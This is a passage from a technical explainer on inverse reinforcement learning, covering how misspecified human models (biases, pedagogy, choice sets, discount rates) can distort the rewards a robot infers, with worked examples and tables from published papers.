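Model 1 loses even though its probabilities match the observed frequencies exactly. The fault is in the prior, which treats the two reward functions as equally common when the data contain three observations of θ1 and six of θ2. Milli and Dragan don't rerun the example with a prior of 1/3 and 2/3, but the calculation is short. In model 1, an observation of x2 now gives θ2 a probability of 2/3, and in model 2 it gives θ2 a probability of 4/5. The inferential likelihoods become:

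| | Uniform prior | Correct prior |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 1/8 = 0.125 | 4/27 ≈ 0.148 |
| Model 2 | 4/27 ≈ 0.148 | 16/125 = 0.128 |

With the correct prior, the better predictor does better again. Model 2 did well before because it doubled the odds of θ2 whenever x2 occurred, which exactly offset the error in the uniform prior. The errors in Ana's digest canceled in the same way.

This cannot have happened in the gridworld experiment. Every participant played each of the eight reward functions once, so the robots' uniform prior was correct.

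When two models of human behavior are both imperfect, the better predictor can still make worse inferences, even with a correct prior. Suppose the grass is equally likely to be fine to walk on or off limits. People walk on it 90% of the time when it is fine and 10% of the time when it isn't, and they set off with their right foot 95% of the time either way. Model A has the correct probability for the first step but puts the chances of walking on the grass at 60% when it is fine and 40% when it isn't. Model B has the correct probabilities for walking on the grass but gives each foot a 50% chance of going first. The averages in this table are geometric means, which suit probabilities that will be multiplied together.

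| | Average probability given to the behavior | Average probability given to the truth about the grass |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Model B | 0.36 | 0.72 |

Model A predicts people better because it accounts for their feet, which provide no information about the grass. A model of the gridworld players could likewise gain accuracy by learning movement habits unrelated to which colors are safe.

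### Fitting a model for inference

Milli and Dragan suggest that a designer who cares most about inference could choose the model with the highest inferential likelihood, but they warn that this makes fitting much harder. Computing the predictive likelihood of a demonstration requires only its probability under the true reward function, while computing the inferential likelihood also requires its probability under every alternative. That is manageable with eight reward functions but much harder when rewards can take any value.

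The remedy also has a weakness when the prior is wrong. The model chosen for inference can compensate for the prior's error, as model 2 did, and it will then mislead the robot if the mix of goals changes. Both kinds of fitting also need demonstrations whose true reward function is known. Ho and colleagues had these because they told participants which colors were safe, but researchers can't assign people's existing preferences in this way.

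The evidence that better prediction failed to help is also narrow, since it comes from one dataset, in small gridworlds with only eight reward functions. The accuracy measure counts only the robot's most probable guess, so it doesn't reflect how confident the robot was. By that measure models A and B would tie, since either would lead the robot to guess that the grass is fine after seeing someone walk on it. Later theoretical work by Hong, Bhatia and Dragan gives more reason for optimism about improving human models.

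Milli and Dragan also took the settings of their pedagogic model from *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2018). Ho, Littman and colleagues had chosen those settings because the simulated paths looked similar to human ones. Other settings might have made a better pedagogic robot.

That 2018 study suggests that pedagogic interpretation can help. New participants watched the same demonstrations and judged which colors were safe. The researchers told some of them that the demonstrator was trying to show them the colors, which put them in the position of the pedagogic robot. Their odds of a correct answer were about 14% higher than those of the other observers, a small difference that only just reached statistical significance. The study found no clear sign that the benefit depended on whether the demonstrator had really been teaching, although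 Milli and Dragan's ranking implies that reading a literal human as a teacher should not help at all. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020), in *Communication in Action*, found that literal and pragmatic computer models followed the same general pattern as these human observers.

The demonstrator's behavior mattered more than the observer's interpretation of it. Demonstrations by teachers multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 1.5. In the original 2016 study, a standard IRL algorithm, which assumes a literal human, also learned the reward function better from people who were teaching. These results support another of Milli and Dragan's suggestions, to make robots easier to teach instead of giving them more elaborate assumptions about their teachers.

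### Newer arguments for pedagogic robots

A robot might not have to commit to either assumption. *Enabling Robots to Infer How End-Users Teach and Learn Through Human-Robot Interaction* (Losey and O'Malley, 2019) proposes that a robot should infer how each person teaches instead of assuming that everyone teaches the same way. *Communication in Action* includes an observer model of this kind, which gave higher odds of deliberate teaching to people who had been asked to teach. But the mixture model was also more flexible than the pedagogic one, and that did not help Milli and Dragan's robot.

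Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) defend pragmatic robots for a different reason in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*. They argue that such robots respond more to what people do, even if their models of people are inaccurate, and so give people more control over the result. In the paper's example, a person and a robot have stacked two blocks and will add one more each. The person wants one of two shapes. The first needs both remaining blocks at the side, and the second needs one at the side and one on top.

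Suppose that one person in five wants the first shape, and that the robot knows this. The person puts a block at the side. Someone who wanted the first shape would always do that, and a literal human who wanted the second would do it half the time. The literal robot's probability for the first shape therefore rises from 1/5 to only

(1/5) / (1/5 + 4/5 × 1/2) = 1/3

and it puts its own block on top, completing the second shape. If the person starts with a block on top instead, the robot adds one at the side and again completes the second shape. Nobody who wants the first shape can get it, however carefully they choose their move. The pragmatic robot assumes that anyone who wanted the second shape would have signaled it by placing a block on top, so it treats a block at the side as a request for the first.

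Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this kind of reasoning is optimal in games where every goal has its own signal and signaling costs nothing. They test it in the block-building example with simulated people and no human data. Their proof assumes a human who signals as the robot expects, so it doesn't cover the pairing that worried Milli and Dragan. The success rates for all four pairings can be worked out from the example:

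| | Pragmatic robot | Literal robot |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic human | 100% | 80% |
| Literal human | 60% | 80% |

The figures match Milli and Dragan's ranking, and the wrong robot does 20 percentage points worse than the right one with either kind of human. The literal robot fails everyone who wants the rarer shape, and they can do nothing about it. The pragmatic robot instead fails people who want the common shape but start at the side, and they could get what they want by learning to put the first block on top.

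## Learning a person's biases and values from the same behavior

If better prediction is harmful because the assumed link between values and behavior is wrong, the obvious remedy is to learn that link from data too. The system would use the same behavior to infer both what a person wants and how they go wrong in pursuing it. This can work when the system has extra information or starts from a good assumption. Without either, it cannot separate the person's values from their biases by observing behavior.

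### A long plan and a late paper

Suppose someone spends 99 days on a boring task in order to reach an important goal on day 100. The theory that they enjoy boring tasks is right on 99 of the 100 days. A theory that includes the goal could predict the behavior better, but a small mistake elsewhere can make its predictions worse overall. For example, the first theory might give the boring task a probability of 99% every day. The second wrongly allows for occasional days off, so it gives the task only 93% on each of the first 99 days, but it gives 99% to what happens on day 100. When the daily probabilities are multiplied together, the behavior is about five times more probable under the first theory, even though that theory is wrong about what the person wants.

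A shortcut to the goal would expose the mistake, because the first theory would predict that the person continues the boring work, but they would take the shortcut. Until one appeared, an assistant that relied on the first theory would keep giving this person boring things to do.

A richer model of behavior can also help. Suppose Alice has nine days to write a paper. Each day she can write it, which takes 1 unit of effort, or wait. Finishing is worth R to her, minus a tiny penalty for each day of delay. If she were rational, she would write the paper on the first day if R were above 1, and otherwise never. But she waits until the ninth day. A learner that assumes she is rational apart from random noise counts each day of waiting as evidence that she doesn't care about finishing, and after six days it assigns a very high probability to finishing being worth less to her than the effort. When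 she writes the paper, the learner attributes her whole record to noise, and its estimate of R goes back roughly to where it started.

Another learner allows for hyperbolic discounting, a bias that makes people give too much weight to whatever is immediate. Suppose Alice divides the value of anything d days away by 1 + d, finishing is worth 2.5, and the benefit arrives the day after she does the work. Writing today is then worth −1 + 2.5/2 = 0.25 to her, and writing tomorrow is worth −1/2 + 2.5/3 ≈ 0.33, so she waits. She makes the same comparison every day until the deadline, when she can no longer wait and writes because 0.25 is more than the 0 she would get from not writing. This learner never becomes confident that Alice doesn't care about the paper.

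That learner had the advantage of knowing which bias to look for. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. A system that models only hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

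### Many explanations for one person

Nobody has a complete list of human biases, and *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that a system cannot discover them from behavior without further assumptions. The paper represents the link between a person's values and behavior as a planner, a function p that takes a reward function R and returns a policy. A policy is a full description of what the person does in every situation. Suppose the system already knows the person's policy π perfectly, so that its predictions cannot improve. It still has to find a planner and a reward function such that p(R) = π.

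Every possible reward function passes this test. For any R, we can define a planner that ignores what it is given and always returns π. Three especially simple pairs fit Alice's behavior:

- **No wants.** Alice's reward is zero whatever happens, and her planner returns the same behavior for every reward function.
- **Perfect rationality.** Alice gets a reward of 1 for each thing she actually does, including each day of waiting, and 0 for anything else. She always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
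- **Perfect irrationality.** Alice gets −1 for each thing she actually does and 0 for anything else, and she always takes the action with the lowest reward.

There is a fourth pair, which is more troubling because it has all the detail of the true one. Define the negative of a planner by −p(R) = p(−R). If Alice's true pair is (p, R), then

−p(−R) = p(R) = π

so the pair (−p, −R) predicts everything she does equally well. According to this pair, Alice wants the paper to stay unwritten but consistently works against her own wishes. An assistant that believed it would try to stop her from finishing.

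Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show how bad this could get. Regret is how far a choice falls short of the best one available. Whatever the system does, its regret is at least half of the largest possible under some reward function that fits the person's behavior.

Watching people in more varied situations doesn't help, because π already specifies what the person does in every situation. This makes the problem worse than the usual ambiguity in IRL. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review that draws on econometrics and machine learning, reports a proof that rewards inferred from sufficiently different environments will carry over to new ones, even if the data don't fully determine those rewards. Results like this assume that we already know how a person's rewards lead to their behavior.

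*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that if a rival to general relativity predicted exactly the same observations, physicists could use either theory. An assistant can't treat theories of Alice's preferences as interchangeable in this way, because it has to act on those preferences. Even perfect predictions of her behavior don't rule out any theory of what she wants. Strictly, this isn't a reversal, because preference learning doesn't get worse as the predictions improve.

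### Why simplicity doesn't help

When several theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that produces them. Their argument has two steps:

1. Any pair that fits the behavior contains the policy, because running the planner on the reward function produces π. So no pair can be much simpler than π itself.
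2. A few extra lines of code turn π into any of the three simple pairs in the list. All three are therefore about as simple as a pair can be.

The negated pair is also about as simple as the true one, since it adds only two minus signs.

Armstrong and Mindermann then argue that a realistic account of a person is more complex than this minimum. One experiment found that the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic planner would have to specify the size of that effect for each product and each person, along with hundreds of other biases. They present this claim as a conjecture and support it mostly with qualitative arguments.

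A reasonable objection to the conjecture is that people's behavior presumably comes from something like goals and planning, so the shortest program for π might itself specify Alice's goals and biases and then combine them. The three simple pairs all contain π, so they would be no simpler than the true pair. But simplicity would still give no firm reason to prefer the true pair to the negated pair, because the programming language determines whether a program needs extra minus signs to describe someone who pursues their goals or someone who works against them.

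Armstrong and Mindermann show that the problem remains when the measure of simplicity counts a program's running time as well as its length. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be equally complex would exclude the three simple pairs, but it would allow other pairs that divide the complexity differently.

### What people assume about each other

People often agree when they judge each other's wishes and weaknesses. Since their theorem also applies to human observers, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not get from observation. They call these assumptions normative because they concern what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behavior. A system that learns values from behavior would need some of these assumptions built in.

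These assumptions serve a different purpose from prediction. In the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", we treat something as a rational agent to predict what it will do. The online essay *preferences as an instinctive stance* contrasts this with how we read someone's preferences when we want to satisfy them.

The weak assumption that people are closer to rational than to perversely irrational lets us discard two bad explanations, the negated pair and the one in which Alice always does what she hates. But that assumption favors the pair in which she is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what she does, which is an extreme form of revealed preference. To exclude that pair, we also have to assume something about her values, such as that nobody wants to wait eight days for its own sake.

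Evans and colleagues tested whether a program with assumptions like these would draw the same inferences as people. They showed 50 participants three trips by someone choosing where to eat. The person went to a donut shop twice and to a vegetarian cafe once, taking a longer route to the cafe that avoided passing a donut shop. The program allowed for hyperbolic discounting and for people who foresee their own temptations. It gave a 59% probability that the person preferred the cafe, and 54% of the participants thought so too. A program that did not allow for the bias inferred that the person preferred donuts. However, the participants' result has a margin of error of 7 points, so it is compatible with an even split. It is better evidence that people consider temptation than that they agree about its effects.

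Armstrong and Mindermann give other reasons to doubt that human judgment supplies a single answer. In one study, Americans and Indians explained the same behavior in systematically different ways. In another, participants disagreed about which answer to a puzzle about risky choices was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. A system that relies on people's assumptions therefore has to use those of particular people.

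Evidence from inside the decision process might reduce the need for assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player with a strong hand who stays in against a confident opponent. She may want to win the money, or she may want to lose to flatter him. If she were a computer program, we could look at the code. A program designed to win would estimate its chance of winning from the cards and stay in if it was above 50%. A program designed to lose would estimate that chance from the opponent's confident manner and stay in if it was below 50%. Both would stay in, but we could tell which aim the program had from its code if we knew what each variable stood for. That would be hard to establish in a human brain.

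### Learning the planner with a neural network

Shah and colleagues tested how far a few added assumptions could go. They simulated demonstrators who moved around grids of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried rewards or penalties. One demonstrator planned perfectly, and the others had one bias each:

- A naive hyperbolic discounter gave in to nearby temptations without foreseeing them.
- A sophisticated hyperbolic discounter took detours to avoid temptation.
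- A myopic demonstrator looked only a few steps ahead.
- An overconfident demonstrator underestimated the chance of slipping onto the wrong square.
- An underconfident demonstrator overestimated it.

Each of the six also had a noisy version that chose moves by the Boltzmann rule, which made twelve in all.

The planner was a neural network that took a map and a reward function and produced moves. Shah and colleagues could adjust the network until its moves matched the demonstrator's if they knew the rewards, or hold the network fixed and adjust the rewards if they trusted the network. They always assumed that a demonstrator plans in the same way on similar maps. To get around Armstrong and Mindermann's result, they added one of two further assumptions. In one method, they assumed that the true rewards were known for 7,000 of the 8,000 demonstrations. They trained the planner on those, then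 used it to infer the rewards behind the other 1,000. In the other method, they assumed that the demonstrator was close to optimal. They first trained the network to imitate a perfect planner, then adjusted the network and the rewards together.

The table shows how much reward a perfect planner would collect using the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the maximum. The averages for the two groups of demonstrators come from the individual scores in the paper's appendix.

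| How the system modeled the demonstrator | Six without noise | Six with noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes optimality | 86.6 | 47.4 | 67.0 |
| Network that assumes Boltzmann rationality | 74.6 | 84.8 | 79.7 |
| Network that learns from known rewards | 86.6 | 92.5 | 89.5 |
| Network that starts near optimal, then learns | 87.0 | 85.8 | 86.4 |
| Network that learns with no such start | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
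| Exact planner that assumes near-optimality | 95.8 | 48.1 | 71.9 |

Learning helped most with demonstrators who were noisy and prone to temptation. For the noisy naive discounter, learning from known rewards scored 98.5%, compared with 77.3% for assuming Boltzmann rationality. It helped little or not at all with demonstrators without noise. For the overconfident demonstrator, assuming optimality even beat learning from known rewards, by 87.5% to 82.1%. Shah and colleagues suggest that a biased demonstrator who ends up on the best square has already revealed most of what the system needs.

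They also replaced the network with an exact planning algorithm. For the perfect demonstrator, it scored 98.1%, about 10 points more than either successful learning method. They conclude that planning with an imprecise network reduces performance far more than learning biases improves it. Their figures support that conclusion only for demonstrators without noise. With noisy demonstrators, the exact planner made the wrong assumption about noise and did far worse than both learning methods, which could adapt. It scored below 9% for two of the noisy demonstrators.

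In the appendix, Shah and colleagues also measured how well each system predicted the demonstrators' moves on new grids, where the rewards stayed the same but the walls had moved. The network that adjusted planner and rewards together without the near-optimal start predicted best for all twelve demonstrators, yet the rewards it inferred were almost useless. It predicted 72.4% of the perfect demonstrator's moves, compared with 62.0% and 63.6% for the two successful learning methods. The exact planner predicted only 25.7% of the same moves, although this figure may be unfairly low because many squares offer several equally good moves.

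To predict so well on rearranged grids, the network must have stored something about where the demonstrator was heading. It probably stored this in a form that only its own learned planner could use, so an ordinary planner that used the result as a reward function performed badly. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem allows this kind of solution. The gap is also much too large to be due to chance, unlike the differences between Milli and Dragan's robots, but the demonstrators in this experiment were simulated.

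*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) extends the idea of known rewards by training a system to infer rewards directly from behavior, using examples of behavior labeled with the reward behind it. These labels are hard to get for real people. *Human irrationality* observes that experimenters would have to infer the rewards themselves, and if they misunderstood people's biases, their labels would be wrong.

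### When biases reveal more

Shah and colleagues' results reflect both the benefit of knowing a bias and the harm from using an imprecise network. *Human irrationality* isolates the benefit by giving the robot an exact model of each simulated person. It covers eight kinds of irrationality, including noise, optimism, loss aversion and three forms of short-sightedness. In small random decision problems with 64 possible reward functions, every kind except loss aversion had at least one setting at which the biased person's behavior revealed more about their values than a rational person's did. At many other settings, especially extreme ones, it revealed less.

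A person's behavior is informative about their values only if they would have behaved differently with different values. Suppose someone likes tea better than coffee, and we want to know whether the difference is 1 unit or 2. A rational person chooses tea every time in both cases, so we cannot learn the answer from their choices. With β equal to 1, a Boltzmann-rational person chooses tea 73% of the time if the difference is 1 unit and 88% if it is 2. We can therefore learn the size of their preference from how often they mistakenly choose coffee.

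Short-sightedness had a similar effect in a driving simulation, where a car had to merge into a lane and the robot considered four possible reward functions. When the driver planned seven steps ahead, all four led to much the same merge, and the robot's average probability for the true one stayed at 25%, no better than guessing. It rose to 44% when the driver planned five steps ahead and to 50% at three. (These averages are geometric means calculated from the reported losses.) The short-sighted drivers who cared most about speed revealed that preference by leaving the road to overtake. The paper suggests that people could be trained to act short-sightedly when they teach robots, but a drawback is that informative behavior is not necessarily good behavior.

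All this depends on how well the robot models the bias. When it treated biased people as Boltzmann-rational, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored their behavior and kept its prior. In many cases, it did much better than with the Boltzmann model if it knew the type of bias but not its strength. It also did better when it knew that a person was short-sighted but assumed the wrong form of short-sightedness. But the robot still needs a precise model to extract the extra information that biases carry.

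*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) varied β, the demonstrator's assumed rationality, in gridworlds and found that slightly underestimating it seemed better than overestimating it. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) argues that even a single question needs more than one value of β, and adjusts it for each response. When a question tends to trigger a bias, lowering β for every answer also discounts the answers that avoided the bias.

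### Options the shopper never saw

A system can also be wrong about which options a person was choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing that a cheaper packet with more peanuts is also on sale. A robot that thinks the shopper compared the two will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

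More data makes this worse. Suppose the robot initially thinks it equally likely that the flashy packet is worth 1 unit more to the shopper or 1 unit less, and that it uses the Boltzmann rule with β equal to 1. After seeing the shopper buy the flashy packet three times, it is 95% sure that the shopper prefers it. The probability it gives to the shopper buying that packet next time rises from 50% to 71%, which is a better forecast because the shopper will buy it again. A robot that knew the shopper had seen only one packet would have learned nothing about the shopper's preference from these purchases, since the shopper would have bought that packet either way.

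In simulated gridworlds, Freedman and colleagues measured how much worse a robot did when it had the wrong list of the person's options instead of the right one. The median loss was zero for every type of error, so most mistakes did not change what the robot did. In the worst type, the robot thought the person could have chosen the best option when they could not, and it also left out some options they did have. The average loss for this type was 2.06 points, with one case close to 25. With this type of error, the person's choice can be the worst item on the robot's list, and the robot then learns the opposite of what the person wants.

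The wrong list sometimes helped. If the person had access to the best option and chose it, a robot that added imaginary alternatives would infer that the person had rejected them. This was correct in a sense, because the person would have rejected those alternatives if they had been available. On average, robots with this type of error did 0.04 points better than robots with the right list, but the results varied so much that the difference could easily be chance.

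Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers favor long lists of options, which make the worst type of error less likely. This would not have helped the peanut shopper, because the robot's list was already too long. The shopper bought the worst item on it because they saw only that packet.

Asking the person to look again might work better. The robot in *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) identifies task features that the first demonstrations left unclear, then asks the person for new demonstrations with those features in mind. It gives each set of demonstrations a separate rationality value for each feature. It can therefore treat the person as careless about a feature at first and careful once the robot has mentioned it, while assuming that what they want stays the same. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) instead tries to estimate attention-related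 biases from people's actions.

### People who are still learning

Biases are easier to learn if they stay the same, but people change as they gain experience, like the film viewer in the work of Abdel Sadek and colleagues who is still trying out genres. Their proof that a system may never learn all of the viewer's values uses a simple case in which someone who always watches thrillers might either dislike everything else or be equally happy with any film.

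The picture improves if the viewer follows the Boltzmann rule and their own estimates of how much they like each genre approach the truth. The system can then count how often they choose each genre and work backward:

estimated value of a genre = (log of its share of choices − average log share) / β

The estimates are relative, so only the differences between genres matter. If the viewer's total error after T choices grows no faster than √T, the system's total error grows only slightly faster than that, and its average error per choice shrinks toward zero. This proves that a system can recover a full set of preferences from someone who starts out ignorant of them. But the formula works only if β is right and the viewer's mistakes fade. If the true β is 2 and the system assumes 1, every difference between genres will look twice as large as it is. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that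 the Boltzmann rule does not capture the limits on human reasoning, and they leave more realistic learners to future work.

A person can also learn in a biased way. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) considers users who react more strongly to positive feedback than to negative feedback. Suppose one user raises their expectations by 20% of every pleasant surprise but lowers them by only 10% of every unpleasant one. Another adjusts by 10% in both directions but gets pleasant surprises twice as large as the first user's. Both users' expectations rise and fall by the same amounts, so a system that sees only their behavior cannot tell which user is biased. The paper proposes that the system diagnose the bias by intervening, using techniques adapted from attacks that tamper with rewards. This would provide evidence that observation cannot, but the system would have to change what users experience.

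## How far a small error in the human model can move the inferred values

Every preference learner will use a link that is at least slightly wrong. If small errors in the link always led to small errors in the inferred values, designers could tolerate them, and each improvement to the link would bring the system closer to what people want. Researchers have reached very different conclusions about whether this holds. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are optimistic that better human models will lead to better inferences. Skalse and Abate warn that very mild errors in the link can produce very large errors in the inferred reward function. Their theorems don't contradict each other, because they rest on different assumptions and different definitions of when two reward functions are close.

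### Two kinds of error

Hong and colleagues describe a reward function with one or more numbers, θ, such as the value of reaching a goal. The person's true numbers are θ*. The robot infers θ̃, the numbers that make the observed behavior most probable under its link. The reward error is the squared distance between the two:

‖θ̃ − θ*‖²

To measure the error in the link, they use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the person's real behavior π* and the behavior π̃ that the link predicts:

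KL = average of [log π*(a) − log π̃(a)]

The average is over the actions a that the person actually takes. The divergence is zero if the link predicts those actions perfectly, and about 0.37 if someone chooses tea 90% of the time and the link predicts 50%.

The divergence depends on the situation and the reward function, so Hong and colleagues define two versions. The worst-case divergence is the largest value across all situations and reward functions. The weighted divergence uses only the person's true reward function and averages over the situations they get into. A human model can have a small weighted divergence and still be badly wrong about people with other values.

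### A quirk in exactly the wrong place

The pessimistic theorem applies when actions vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel. For any link, any recorded actions and any limit on the worst-case divergence, however small, there is a possible demonstrator who stays within that limit and whose most likely actions are the recorded ones, but whose true reward function is far from the one the robot infers. The paper states that the squared error exceeds half of the largest squared distance between any two settings of θ. That seems too high when the robot's guess is in the middle of the range. On a scale from 0 to 1, a guess of 0.5 can be wrong by at most 0.5, so the squared error is at most 0.25, below the stated 0.5. The construction guarantees about a quarter of the largest squared distance, which is still a large error from an arbitrarily small flaw in the link.

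The proof works backward from the data. In the paper's example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. They get more reward from low numbers if their θ is near 0 and from high numbers if it is near 1. The robot uses the Boltzmann rule, observes the person pick 1, and infers a θ near 1. But this person's θ is near 0, and people like them are unusually likely to pick numbers in a tiny interval around 1, where the probability density is a billion times what the Boltzmann rule predicts.

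Suppose the interval covers the last trillionth of the scale. The person then picks a number inside it about 6 times in 10,000, so the divergence is only about 0.01. But if they do, the robot's conclusion is almost as wrong as it can be.

Hong and colleagues think such cases are unlikely in practice, because the quirk has to coincide with the recorded actions. Their view fits the numbers here, since in 9,994 cases out of 10,000 this person would have picked something else and the quirk would have done no harm. The recorded action is the "most likely" one only in that the probability density peaks there.

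### When the error stays in proportion

Their optimistic theorem gives a limit on the reward error:

average of ‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × weighted divergence

The average is over the sets of demonstrations that the person might have produced. If the weighted divergence halves, so does the limit.

The theorem requires strong log-concavity, which means that the logarithm of an action's probability, plotted against θ, must bend downward everywhere with a curvature of at least c. The curve can therefore have only one peak and no flat stretches. Hong and colleagues give the example of someone who already prefers chocolate ice cream to vanilla. Making chocolate more rewarding should never make them switch to vanilla. More generally, once an action starts to become less likely as θ rises, it cannot become more likely again.

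With plenty of data, the theorem follows in three steps:

1. No setting of θ can make the behavior more probable, on average, than the process that really produced it. At θ*, the link's average log-probability falls short of that ceiling by exactly the weighted divergence. Moving from θ* to θ̃ can therefore improve the fit by at most that amount.
2. θ̃ is the peak of a curve that bends by at least c, so a point at distance d from it fits worse by at least (c/2) × d².
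3. Since θ* is such a point, (c/2) × d² is at most the weighted divergence.

Log-concavity can fail in simple settings. In one of the paper's examples, a person in the middle of a three-by-three grid can go up to reach something worth the larger of θ and 10 − θ. Going up is the best choice only when θ is below 4 or above 6, so a robot that sees the person go up has two separate ranges of θ to choose from.

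Even when the condition holds, c may be very small. For a Boltzmann-rational choice between chocolate and vanilla, c depends on how strong the preference could be. If the two flavors can differ by at most 1 unit, 2/c is about 10. It rises to 300 for a maximum difference of 5 units, and to about 44,000 for 10. c shrinks because someone who strongly prefers chocolate chooses it nearly every time, so their choices barely change if the preference becomes stronger.

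### Whether every improvement helps

Hong and colleagues write that if their assumptions hold, refining the human model will "monotonically improve" the learned reward. Their theorem shows only that the upper limit on the error falls, so the error itself can rise while staying below that limit.

Suppose Carol likes tea and coffee equally, but habit adds half a unit to tea's appeal in the afternoon and subtracts half a unit in the morning. Under the Boltzmann rule, she chooses tea 62% of the time in the afternoon and 38% in the morning. A robot whose model of Carol leaves out habit sees her choose tea half the time overall and correctly infers that she has no preference. An engineer then adds the afternoon habit to the model, with exactly the right strength. The robot now attributes some of the afternoon tea to habit but still treats the morning coffee as evidence of her preference, so it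 infers that she prefers coffee by a quarter of a unit.

| Habits included in the link | Weighted divergence | Limit on the squared error | Actual squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.030 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Afternoon only | 0.015 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The limits assume that Carol's preference is between −1 and 1. All three links satisfy the log-concavity condition. The change halved the error in the link, but it removed only one of two errors that had been canceling each other out. The theorem is also compatible with Milli and Dragan's finding that a link can predict teachers much better without improving a robot's inferences.

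The weighted divergence can be large even when the link forecasts behavior well, because it compares what a person does with what the link predicts *for someone with that person's true values*. If smoking is really worth −1.8 to Bob, the plain Boltzmann link predicts that he accepts 14% of the cigarettes he is offered. He accepts 90%, so the divergence is about 1.45 and the theorem guarantees very little. Yet the same link forecasts his behavior perfectly with the wrong value of +2.2. We would already need to know Bob's true values to calculate the divergence.

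### Gridworlds and a lunar lander

Hong and colleagues also ran experiments in three gridworlds, where simulated people could head for a distant goal worth 3 points or stop at a nearer one worth 1. Each move had a 30% chance of going in the wrong direction. Some people underestimated that chance, and others cared too little about the future. The robot assumed they were noisily optimal and inferred the value of the distant goal. Small divergences consistently went with small reward errors.

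The results were similar in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The robot had to infer where the pad was. Some simulated pilots misjudged the power of the engines, and others were still learning to fly.

The researchers then recorded 10 human players, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. They trained a program to imitate the players' combined flights and treated it as the true human policy. The robot's human model started as a nearly optimal pilot, and the researchers moved it toward the true policy by raising the probability that it acted like the imitation program. The reward error fell as the model got closer to that policy, and no small divergence produced a disastrous inference.

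This is encouraging, but the experiment could easily have missed errors that cancel out, because mixing in more of the true policy shrinks every error together. If we gradually mixed Carol's real behavior into the habit-free link, the robot would infer the right preference at every step. Engineers who study one bias at a time are more likely to remove one error and leave the error that offset it. Each experiment also had only one unknown number for the robot to infer, which matters for the comparison with Skalse and Abate's results.

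### What the standard links tolerate

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study the case where a person follows one link, g, but the robot assumes another, f. They assume the robot observes the person's policy perfectly and finds a reward function that explains it under f. They call f robust to misspecification with g if every reward function found this way is equivalent to the true one, whatever the true one is. The link f must also lead to an equivalent reward function when it is correct, and it must be able to explain any behavior that g produces.

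Two reward functions can be equivalent by a weaker or a stronger standard. The weaker standard requires that the same policies be best for both, and the stronger requires that both rank all policies in the same order. The table shows which mistakes each common link tolerates.

| Assumed link | Robot still learns which policies are best | Robot still learns the full ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect optimality | No mistakes tolerated | Not guaranteed even if the link is correct |
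| Boltzmann rationality | Tolerates anyone who takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | Tolerates only a wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | Tolerates some mistakes, with no simple description | Tolerates only a wrong weight on randomness |

The maximum causal entropy link assumes that people maximize their reward plus a bonus for acting randomly, and the weight sets the size of the bonus.

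The Boltzmann link meets the weaker standard for almost any pattern of mistakes, as long as the best action remains the most common one. This condition excludes Bob, whose most common action is the wrong one, and Alice, who usually put off her paper when she should have written it. Under the stronger standard, the Boltzmann link's β can be wrong, because rescaling the inferred values leaves the ranking unchanged.

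### A small mistake about patience

None of these links is robust to a wrong discount rate, the number γ between 0 and 1 by which a person multiplies the value of a reward for each step they have to wait. In their 2023 paper, Skalse and Abate showed that a robot with the wrong γ may fail to learn which policies are best, but they expected a nearly correct γ to give a similar ranking of policies. A year later, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* proved that this is not guaranteed.

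The paper explains the problem with a choice between a direct route and a detour. Suppose, to add some numbers, that going straight home is worth 1 to someone and that both legs of a detour through the park are worth nothing. The person's γ is 0.90, and they go straight home. The robot assumes a γ of 0.89 and considers two reward functions:

| Reward function | Straight home | First leg | Second leg | Detour's value if γ = 0.89 | Detour's value if γ = 0.90 |
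|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true one | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| An alternative | 1 | −890 | 1,000 | 0 | 10 |

When γ is 0.89, the second leg of the alternative is worth 890 in advance and exactly offsets the first. Both reward functions therefore predict the same behavior, so the robot cannot tell them apart however long it watches. But if the robot adopts the alternative and someone then corrects γ to 0.90, the robot will send the person through the park.

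The theorem applies to any environment where actions make a difference, and to any mistake about γ, however small. The distance between two reward functions is 0 if they rank all policies the same way and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Unrelated reward functions are typically about 0.5 apart. If γ is wrong, the theorem rules out guaranteeing any limit below 0.5 on the distance between the true and inferred reward functions. Designers are likely to get γ wrong, since published estimates of people's discount rates vary widely.

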